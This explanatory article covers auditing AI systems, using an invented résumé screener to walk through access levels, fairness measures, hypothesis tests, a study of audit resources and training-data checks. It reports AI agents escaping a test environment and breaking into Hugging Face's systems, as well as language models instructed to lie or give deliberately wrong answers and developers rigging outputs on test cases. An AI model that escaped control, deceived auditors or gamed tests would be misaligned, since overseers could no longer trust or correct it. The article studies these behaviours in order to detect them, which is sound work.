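# Access to training data, design decisions and outputs for auditing AI systems

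## What an AI audit checks and what an auditor can be given

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of how people build and use it, against criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about its product. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the practice with car regulation in the United States, where government agencies test vehicles against safety rules and check manufacturers' published fuel economy figures. The organisation being audited, called the auditee, may have built the system or only bought it.

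A test is only part of an audit. It produces an observation, such as the share of cases a model got right on a given day. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must then judge whether the observations are enough to support the claim being audited, and state what they leave open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms one specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. An audit can combine both.

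### Who carries out an audit

Internal auditors work for the auditee. Contracted auditors, whom Cen and Alur call "external", are outsiders hired by the auditee under an agreement that usually sets the scope of the work. Independent third parties, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, are neither part of the auditee nor hired by it. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more loosely to include auditors paid by the audited company, though they call for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

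New York City also defines auditor independence in law. It requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and its rules (American Legal Publishing) disqualify an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or who has a direct financial interest in either. An auditing firm that the employer hires can still qualify. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling a product team's checks of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than "audit".

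Independent auditors tend to get less access than internal teams. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists what each kind of auditor can typically see. Internal teams can examine the whole model, trusted outside auditors get partial access, and researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users can only try inputs and look at the outputs. Regulators get less access than internal teams but more than trusted outside auditors.

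### An example: a résumé screener

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. In an invented example, a retail chain buys a screening product from a software vendor. An applicant uploads a résumé, and a parser converts the file into text and fields such as job titles and dates. A model turns these into a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to estimate how likely a recruiter would be to invite the applicant to an interview. Applicants who score 0.60 or more go on to a recruiter, who reads the résumé and decides whether to interview them. Everyone else gets a rejection email.

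The model here is only the component that computes the score. The system also includes the parser, the threshold, the email, the screen on which recruiters see the results, and the recruiters' habits. A good model can be part of a bad system. If the parser drops the right-hand column of a two-column résumé, the model scores only part of the applicant's history, and a test that feeds clean text straight into the model will not reveal the fault. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a result about one component as if it settled the question for the whole system. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules do not specify whether a bias audit covers the hiring tool alone or the entire decision process around it.

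### How the model came about, and the evidence each stage leaves

*Data collection.* The vendor gathers 20,000 past applications from its clients. This leaves the dataset and, if the vendor kept them, records of where each batch came from and what the vendor deleted.

*Labelling.* Each application needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. The vendor labels an application 1 if recruiters invited the applicant at the time and 0 if they didn't. A model trained on these labels learns to imitate past recruiters, whether or not they picked good employees. The labels still exist, and the instructions for assigning them may too.

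The vendor's engineers write the *objective*, a formula for the error that training should reduce. It might count rejecting a strong candidate as worse than accepting a weak one. The formula is in the source code, and the reasons for it may be in design notes.

*Training.* An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a score, until the error stops falling. The weights remain after training, along with the settings and logs.

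*Model selection.* The vendor trains several candidate models, compares them on applications held back from training, and picks one. The comparison produces internal test results, including results for the rejected models. The rejected models' results can be revealing because the same data and method can yield equally accurate models that behave differently, which researchers call model multiplicity.

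*Decision threshold.* The retail chain, not the vendor, sets the threshold at 0.60, because its recruiters can read about 450 résumés a month. The only evidence may be one line in a settings file and an email explaining the choice.

*Deployment.* Daily use produces logs of inputs, scores and decisions, a history of software versions, and complaints from applicants.

Two companies hold the evidence, so an auditor who has an agreement only with the retail chain may get the logs and the threshold but none of the training data. Diakopoulos writes that auditors may need access to several organisations, because companies that deploy AI often rely on models from other developers.

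### Robustness

Robustness is how far a system keeps performing correctly when its inputs are altered, unusual or chosen by an adversary. Each condition needs its own test because, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify what is being tested, the expected behaviour, the condition and the pass mark. One of their examples is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity.

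For the résumé screener, ordinary variation means a PDF instead of a Word file, a misspelt job title, or dates in a different order. These differences should barely change the score. An auditor can measure their effect by altering a set of résumés in these ways and comparing the share of correct decisions before and after.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Suppose the vendor's 20,000 applications were mostly for office jobs and the chain begins hiring warehouse staff. Each résumé may look ordinary, but the mix has changed, so the model's accuracy on the old mix is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new one.

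Adversarial inputs come from someone who is trying to make the system fail. An applicant might paste the whole job advertisement into a résumé in white text on a white background, so that the parser reads it but a recruiter doesn't see it. Average performance on typical résumés is of little use to the auditor in this case, because the adversary picks the worst case. The auditor has to search for that worst case and state what the imagined attacker knows and can do. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model.

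### Fairness

Owotogbe and colleagues define a fair system as one that avoids unjustified differences in outcomes for people or groups based on their characteristics. Auditors usually start with statistics that compare groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the retail chain in one month. A panel of experienced recruiters reads every résumé without seeing the scores and marks each applicant as qualified or unqualified.

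| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed by the screener | 300 | 140 |
| Qualified, according to the panel | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified and passed | 240 | 120 |
| Unqualified and passed | 60 | 20 |

A group's selection rate is the number who passed divided by the number who applied. The rate is 300/600 = 0.50 for men and 140/400 = 0.35 for women. Four common measures follow.

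- Demographic parity gap = selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B. Here it is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.
- Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often. For women it is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.
- True positive rate = qualified people who passed ÷ all qualified people. It is 240/300 = 0.80 for men and 120/200 = 0.60 for women, a gap of 20 points.
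- False positive rate = unqualified people who passed ÷ all unqualified people. It is 60/300 = 0.20 for men and 20/200 = 0.10 for women, a gap of 10 points.

New York City's hiring rules prescribe the impact ratio, as NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out. Calculating the impact ratio or the demographic parity gap requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. The true and false positive rates also require a judgement about who was actually qualified, which the screener's own logs do not contain. In this example, the panel finds half of the men and half of the women qualified, so a difference in qualifications, as judged by the panel, cannot account for the gap in selection.

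Whether an audit finds a system fair can depend on which measure of fairness it uses. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates. The developer replied that COMPAS was fair by another measure, calibration, which roughly means that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the numbers can therefore choose one that gives the result they want.

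### Transparency

Transparency is the extent to which people outside the development team can learn and check how a system was made and why it gives its outputs. Disclosure, one of its two parts, is information about the system as a whole, such as the data it learned from, its objective and the results of internal tests. It can range from a model card, which is a short summary sheet, to the full record of training and testing. Cen and Alur note that when the social media platform X published the structure of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed.

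Explanation concerns a single output, such as why an applicant scored 0.58. A vendor could publish every detail of its training process and still be unable to explain that score, or it could attach a fluent reason to every rejection and disclose nothing else. The reason also has to be true. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that emphasises explanation accuracy, meaning that an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output.

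### One applicant, three output representations

Output representation is the form in which a result reaches the auditor. If the auditor sees only decisions, the applicant who scored 0.58 has the same "no" as someone who scored 0.05. Her score shows that she missed the threshold by 0.02, and a full list of scores would let the auditor work out who would have passed at 0.55. An explanation might attribute a loss of 0.09 to a fourteen-month gap in her employment. If that is right, she would have passed without the gap, and the auditor has reason to test whether the screener penalises people who took time off to care for children. But the explanation comes from a separate procedure and can be wrong. Casper and colleagues report that methods which use only inputs and outputs often fail to identify what caused a decision.

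New York's rules use different calculations for different representations. The auditor compares selection rates for a tool that selects people and scoring rates for a tool that scores them. ADP TotalSource (2026), a human-resources service, describes a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The representation can also be a set of probabilities across several possible answers, or the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes when turning a résumé into a score.

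### Levels of access

What an auditor can do with any of this depends on the access they have. Casper and colleagues distinguish four main kinds of access and identify the techniques each permits. The table applies their scheme to the résumé screener.

| Access | What the auditor gets | One thing it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A free choice of inputs, and the outputs | Submitting the same résumé under two names and comparing the results |
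| Grey-box | Some internal signals too, such as the probabilities behind an output | Using those probabilities to steer a search for inputs that flip the decision |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain it | Using gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in the input, to build stronger attacks |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and details of use | Tracing a bias to the labels in the training data |

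The applicant's score of 0.58 is black-box evidence if the recruiter's screen displays scores, because it is then an ordinary output. If the screen shows only "pass" or "reject", the score is an internal signal and counts as grey-box evidence.

In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still cannot evaluate its training data, and one who has only documents cannot test the model. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access can ever be enough on its own, though Cen and Alur, who defend it, treat it as the minimum.

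The names for these levels of access are not standard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* places fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, under white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places it under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and records, but not the model's internals. A retail chain that promises its auditor "grey-box access" could therefore mean the probabilities behind each score or a folder of last month's logs, so the agreement should list the files, signals and queries.

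## Turning a claim into a test and choosing the access it needs

"The résumé screener is fair" is too vague to test until someone names a quantity, a population and a limit. The claim might become "among people who apply to the retail chain, the selection rates of men and women differ by at most 10 percentage points", which applicants' records could disprove.

Cen and Alur put claims of this kind into one general form. They write f for the system and g(f) for a number that measures how far the system exceeds a limit, so the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For a gap in selection rates:

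g(f) = |selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B| − η

Here η (eta) is the largest gap the standard allows. Other claims can be written in the same form. For a safety requirement, g(f) can be the worst error on any input in a specified set, minus the worst error allowed. For individual fairness, which means that similar people should get similar treatment, g(f) can be the largest ratio, over all pairs of applicants, of the difference in their scores to the difference between the applicants, minus a limit.

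The limit has to come from a law, a standard or a contract, because statistics cannot supply it. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US discrimination law, a practice has a disparate impact if a protected group's impact ratio is below 0.8 (*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, 2025). For example, if the protected group's selection rate is 40% and the comparison group's is 50%, the ratio is exactly 0.8. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), courts generally also require that the disparity be too large to blame on chance, large enough to matter in practice, and caused by the practice in dispute. With a million applicants, a gap of one percentage point can be too large to blame on chance but too small to matter in practice.

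### Who has to prove what

A hypothesis test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the evidence against it is strong enough. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance takes g(f) ≤ 0 as the null hypothesis and has to prove a violation. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the null hypothesis is g(f) > 0, and the company has to prove that it complies.

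The choice can decide the result. In the hypothetical month of applications, the gap in selection rates was 15 points, above the limit of 10. But one month's applicants are a sample, and another month would produce a different gap. A 90% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true gap in 90% of repeated samples, runs from about 9.8 to 20.2 points.

An auditor who presumes compliance asks how often a screener with a true gap of exactly 10 points would show a gap of 15 or more by chance. This would happen about 5.6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the auditor cannot reject the presumption and the screener passes. An auditor who presumes non-compliance asks whether the same 1,000 applications prove that the gap is at most 10 points. They fall far short of proving it, so the screener fails.

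The rules for New York City's hiring law call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant" but, as Cen and Alur point out, do not specify a null hypothesis. If auditors presume compliance, an employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible, and the rules do not say how long a period the data must cover. The requirement can also be impossible to meet. A significance test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm one, so if auditors presume compliance and the tool does comply, more data will not produce a significant result except by chance.

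*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) addresses this problem with an equivalence test called TOST ("two one-sided tests"). The company passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the allowed gap. If the interval straddles the limit, as it does for the screener, the verdict is "Insufficient Information" and the auditor collects more data before closing the audit. The paper puts the burden of proof on the company because the company controls the system. It also warns that, with a large enough sample, a test whose null hypothesis is a gap of exactly zero will flag any difference, including differences that the regulator allows.

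"Insufficient information" is the most accurate of the three verdicts for the screener, because a pass would hide an observed gap well above the limit and a fail would treat missing data as proof.

### The two errors and the cut-off between them

An auditor can find a violation in a system that complies, which is a false positive, or miss one in a system that doesn't, which is a false negative. The significance level is the false positive rate the auditor will accept, often 5%. Power is the chance of catching a real violation of a given size, so 80% power means a false negative rate of 20%.

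Suppose an auditor samples 384 men and 384 women, and the null hypothesis is that the screener passes both groups at the same rate. If the true pass rate is 50% for each group, a cut-off of 7 points gives a false positive in about 5% of audits, because chance alone produces a larger observed gap that often. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the observed gap exceeds 7 points in about 80% of audits. Raising the cut-off to 10 points would bring false positives below 1%, but the auditor would then miss half of all true 10-point gaps.

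With a fixed sample, the auditor can reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other. The standard approach, as Cen and Alur describe it, is to set the highest acceptable false positive rate and then look for the test that catches the most violations. Both rates also depend on the auditor's assumptions about how the evidence arose, which Cen and Alur call a model. For example, the auditor may assume that the sampled applicants resemble the people the screener will judge. If distribution shift breaks that assumption, the 5% and 80% rates no longer apply.

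### How many applicants the test needs

The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two selection rates are p₁ and p₂. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5%, counting gaps in either direction), and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%).

- To tell 50% from 40%: 2.80² × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384 applicants per group.
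- To tell 50% from 45%: 2.80² × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 applicants per group.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size. The formula is not specific to AI. *Genetic background and immune response in paracoccidioidomycosis*, a study of a fungal disease, uses it to calculate how many patients a genetic comparison needs. A slightly different version in *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning medical studies, gives sample sizes of about 388 and 1,565.

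The retail chain receives 400 applications from women each month, so one month of data is enough to look for a 10-point gap, but a 5-point gap takes about four months. The vendor may update the model during that time, which would mix two versions in the sample. An auditor who can query the model avoids the wait by running four months of stored résumés through the current version in an afternoon.

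These sample sizes are for detecting whether a gap exists. Deciding whether a gap exceeds a limit is harder when the true gap is close to that limit. If a screener's true selection rates for two groups are 50% and 40%, their ratio is exactly four-fifths, and even in an enormous sample the observed ratio could fall on either side of the four-fifths limit by chance.

Small groups are a bigger problem in practice. If an auditor compares two groups of 50 people, such as women over 55 from two ethnic groups, the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 26 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to reject the assumption of fairness. According to the same work, standard measures with fixed limits often flag noise as violations in small combined groups and miss real disparities in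 larger ones. A report on such a group should therefore give the smallest gap the audit could have detected, because readers may otherwise take "no significant difference" as evidence of fairness.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no gap exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits of the same system have the same problem, and that reusing data from one audit to the next invalidates the basic guarantees. Black-box access helps a little because an auditor who chooses each query based on the previous answers can detect more violations at the same false positive rate.

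### Matching the claim to the access

Some claims need evidence that extra queries will not supply. The table gives the lowest level of access that could settle each type of claim, assuming the evidence is genuine.

| Type of claim | Example for the screener | Weakest access that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A group gap | Selection rates for men and women differ by at most 10 points | Black-box, with a representative sample of résumés and each applicant's group |
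| Resistance to specified alterations | Saving a Word résumé as a PDF changes fewer than 1% of decisions | Black-box |
| Resistance to an adversary | No hidden text can turn a rejection into a pass | Black-box to disprove it with one example; white-box for strong support, though still not proof |
| A truthful disclosure | The vendor trained the model on 20,000 past applications and removed the names | Outside-the-box: the dataset, code and training records |
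| A responsible process | The vendor compared candidate models for group gaps before choosing one | Outside-the-box: internal test results and design notes |

Cen and Alur doubt that New York's bias audits need anything stronger than black-box access, because the law concerns outcomes and its measures are rates. A selection rate is an average over a population, which a random sample estimates well.

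The claim about hidden text covers every possible résumé, so an auditor can disprove it with one successful trick but can't prove it with any number of failed ones, because the next might work. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A failed search is stronger evidence for the claim when the auditor had white-box access and could use stronger attacks.

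Before requesting access, an auditor should sort the vendor's disclosures by what it takes to check them. If the vendor publishes an accuracy figure, the auditor can check it with queries and a set of correctly labelled résumés. If the vendor describes its training data, queries can at best raise suspicion, so someone has to look at the data. If the vendor claims it followed a responsible process, someone has to examine that process, because a careful vendor and a lucky one can sell models that behave identically.

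### Is black-box access enough?

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn by querying a model, which is known as black-box access. Cen and Alur consider this access to the trained model the minimum an audit needs and often the best balance between competing interests. Casper and colleagues say it is insufficient for rigorous audits.

Cen and Alur's main argument is that other evidence doesn't single out the model being audited. The same training data, training procedure or untrained model structure can lead to many different models, which is called model multiplicity. For example, two models trained on the vendor's 20,000 applications could have gaps of 3 and 15 points. An auditor has to query the model that the retail chain uses to find out how large its gap is.

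Cen and Alur add that querying a system has several practical advantages. Queries reveal little about trade secrets or private data, and an auditor can run them before release and on situations that have not yet come up. The same test also works on different models, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form, so a regulator could apply one procedure to a whole industry. Human recruiters are harder to audit this way because they would have to spend hours judging test applications and could behave better than usual while doing it. Cen and Alur believe an AI system's answers, by contrast, are sure to reflect how it behaves in practice.

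That last belief is the weakest part of their case. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur do list protection against manipulation as future work.

Casper and colleagues object more broadly that queries show only the symptoms of a problem. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Through queries alone, they cannot separate the model from the filters around it. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. When queries do reveal a fault, they provide little information about how to repair it.

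White-box access can also supply evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for flattery. Access to the model's activations lets the auditor also test whether a classifier can tell from them if a user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can, the chatbot has nothing to base the flattery on.

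The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur grant that black-box audits cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may give an injured person little help in seeking a remedy. Replying directly to Casper and colleagues, they agree that broader access allows deeper audits, and say they wanted to explore how much auditors can achieve with the limited access they usually get. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give an earlier, blunter version of Cen and Alur's argument. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and consider it "more than enough" in many cases.

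Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different goals. Cen and Alur consider an auditor who has a fixed criterion, such as a legal limit on a selection gap, and needs a procedure that works on many systems. Casper and colleagues' goals are to find unknown problems, encourage responsible development, increase transparency and help developers fix faults. A city inspector who wants to know whether the screener's gap exceeds 10 points gains little from the model's weights. But if an applicant sues and the court wants to know whether the vendor knew about the gap, it needs the vendor's test results and emails, because querying the screener can't show what the vendor knew.

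Researchers still disagree about how much access auditors should have by default. Casper and colleagues worry that black-box audits will become the norm and that weak audits will create unwarranted trust in a system. Cen and Alur worry that broad access will erode companies' competitive advantage and expose systems to attack, and that regulators cannot tailor an audit to the inner workings of every system. Brundage and colleagues take a middle position on the most advanced models, asking for at least black-box access, preferably with control over settings such as how long the model reasons, and for deeper access on high-stakes questions. They note that developers currently decide what access outsiders get, and that deeper access is rare. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that growing secrecy among AI companies makes black-box methods more attractive. That is a good reason to improve those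 methods, but it doesn't affect whether they are sufficient.

### Measuring what access is worth

Neither side of the dispute measured how much an audit improves with each step up in access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in three simulated audits and examined how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or computing power. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Alur.

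In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than the minimum that Cen and Alur call for.

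The study's framework has seven steps.

1. Choose the property to audit, such as a classifier's fairness gap.
2. Choose a measure of the auditor's performance, such as the average error of the estimated gap.
3. Design a probe, a small model that plays the auditor. It takes in whatever the auditor can see and gives an estimate. Researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer.
4. List the resources to vary and the amounts to try. Goyal and colleagues varied the access to the model, the number of queries, and the computing power, which they measured by the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the probe.
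5. Train and score a probe for every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves that join combinations with the same score. If one curve joins "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

Only a researcher who has full access and already knows the answers can do all this, so the method can help plan audits but not carry them out. The scores are also lower bounds, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

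#### Estimating a fairness gap

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data in which each input had five values, one of which marked the group. During training, they rewarded or penalised group differences so that the gap in positive decisions between the two groups varied widely across classifiers. The probe estimated each classifier's gap using between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's answers.

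More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (4 to 10 percentage points on the scale used for the screener) for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifier's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access helped little because the gap is the difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

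The finding about queries fits the sample-size formula, but the finding about computing power results more from the study's method. An auditor can estimate this gap with almost no computing by subtracting one observed rate from another. The study instead used probes that had to learn the task from long lists of inputs, and with 50 or 100 queries, the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

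#### Catching a falsified answer

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute input to resemble the original but produce the opposite decision with similar confidence. The probe took one query and one reported response as input and predicted whether the response was honest.

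They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of falsified answers a detector catches against the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Because AUROC covers every cut-off, an auditor with a good detector still has to choose one by deciding how many false accusations to accept.

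When the probe saw only yes-or-no decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had, because a "no" looks the same for every résumé. Seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average. Among the model's hidden layers, which are its internal stages of calculation, the one closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle one added almost nothing, and the one closest to the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

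These gains depend on how clever the cheating is. In an earlier version, Goyal and colleagues took the most similar input with the opposite decision. Such inputs lie close to the classifier's dividing line, so their raw scores were close to zero, and those scores alone were enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. An auditor who asks for scores as well as decisions will therefore catch careless cheating but may miss more careful methods.

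#### Catching a lying language model

The third task used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model had a hidden instruction to answer true-or-false questions either honestly or deceptively. In one case, a model first correctly described Bishkek as a city, then called it a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Its access then expanded in steps, first to a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its words, then to hidden layers, from the output inwards.

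Adding one hidden layer to the probe raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

The results behind these averages differed between models. From the reply text alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A standard that set the required access by testing one model could be wrong for another.

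The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and deliberately choosing a wrong answer to such a user's question. On the wrong answers, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Extra access sometimes lowered the score. The Llama probe scored 0.57 on these wrong answers with word probabilities, and 0.49 when it also had every available hidden layer. More training transcripts also lowered the average score on new kinds of lies whenever the probe used hidden layers.

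Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. This is plausible because the researchers included that instruction when they ran the transcripts through the models to record the hidden layers. The possibility makes the 0.92 result weaker evidence for internal access than it seems, since a model that lies of its own accord would have no such instruction for the probes to recognise. An auditor who buys or builds a lie detector should find out which kinds of lie it has detected besides those in its training set.

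#### How far the results reach

The study partly supports both sides. Its fairness result supports Cen and Alur's view that queries are largely sufficient for measuring a gap between groups, while its result on falsified answers agrees with Casper and colleagues that outputs alone can leave an auditor without usable evidence. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit goal. For the retail chain, an agreement could give the auditor 1,560 stored résumés per group and the raw score behind every decision, but no access to the weights.

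The evidence is thin for much larger systems. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers on artificial data with five input values, whereas a résumé screener reads whole documents. The third used benchmark conversations, not a live audit. None of the tasks varied access to training data, model weights or internal documents, so the study does not test the value of outside-the-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite one relevant earlier experiment, in which teams of auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not.

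## Examining the training data

To audit the résumé screener's training data, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to the 20,000 past applications, their labels and any records of how the vendor assembled them. Proving that the vendor trained the screener on these files is a separate task. Once that is done, the auditor can examine the dataset in roughly the order the vendor built it.

### Where the records came from

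For each batch of records, the auditor needs to know the source, the dates and the terms on which the vendor obtained it. Some developers must publish part of this information by law, but usually only as a summary. Suppose 14,000 of the applications came from office employers that had warned applicants about reuse, and 6,000 came from a retailer that hadn't. The retailer's applicants had no way to learn what happened to their résumés, which is a failure of transparency and may be illegal. The dates also help the auditor plan robustness tests. If every batch dates from before 2021, the auditor knows to test the screener on newer job titles.

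### Who is represented

The auditor counts each group in the data and compares the counts with the people the system will judge. Small groups matter because errors on them have little effect on training. If women over 55 sent 600 of the 20,000 applications, a model that got a third of theirs wrong would lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy, and the vendor might never notice. The auditor can use the counts to decide where to look for unfairness, but a well-represented group can still be treated unfairly if its labels are bad. If the vendor has deleted names, ages and sex, the auditor has to get group membership from another source before counting.

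### How often the labels are wrong

To estimate label errors, the auditor asks experienced recruiters to re-read a random sample without seeing the original labels. Suppose they find 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and the original recruiters had invited 90 of the men but only 70 of the women. A model that copied those labels perfectly would reject 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women. It would also score 100% on the vendor's accuracy test, because the test's labels contain the same mistakes as the training data.

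The panel can be wrong too, so at least two people should read each résumé independently. If they often disagree, the auditor can't blame every mismatch on the old labels. Whether a past invitation was the right thing to predict is a design question.

### What the vendor filtered out

The finished dataset doesn't contain the records the vendor threw away, so the auditor also needs the raw collection and the filtering code. For example, the vendor might have dropped every résumé its parser couldn't read. If most of those had two columns, the model was trained on few two-column résumés. A test set drawn from the surviving records will then leave out the applicants the system handles worst.

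Some developers publish their filters. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data of its language model OLMo 2, and *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the thresholds. Code had to come from GitHub projects with at least two stars, a mark of approval from other users. Questions from the Stack Exchange forums needed at least three votes, and answers at least five. An auditor who knows this can test the model on the kinds of code that few people star.

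A filter can also let through material that it should have caught. LAION-5B is a public index of billions of web images and their captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the index for images of child sexual abuse. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers relied mainly on tools such as PhotoDNA, which compute a fingerprint of each image and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. They did not view the images. They reported matches to the authorised US clearing house, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outsiders validated 1,008 of them, according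 to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

Fortune (2023) reports that many researchers had assumed image generators produced abusive pictures by combining adult pornography with harmless photographs of children. The audit offered a more direct explanation, that the training data included abusive images, although finding an image in the data doesn't show how much it influenced any model.

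LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links out of about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. At roughly one in 2.5 million, an auditor who checked 100,000 links at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one. Searching against a list worked far better, but it can't prove a dataset clean because it finds only images already on the list. LAION also removed private data that Human Rights Watch had identified.

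Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised the new version of the index but called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to obtain until Runway ML removed it that same week.

### Whether test items leaked in

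A test item has leaked if the model met it, or a close copy of it, during training. Take a test of 1,000 items, 200 of which were in the training data. The model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the other 800:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 19% + 48% = 67%

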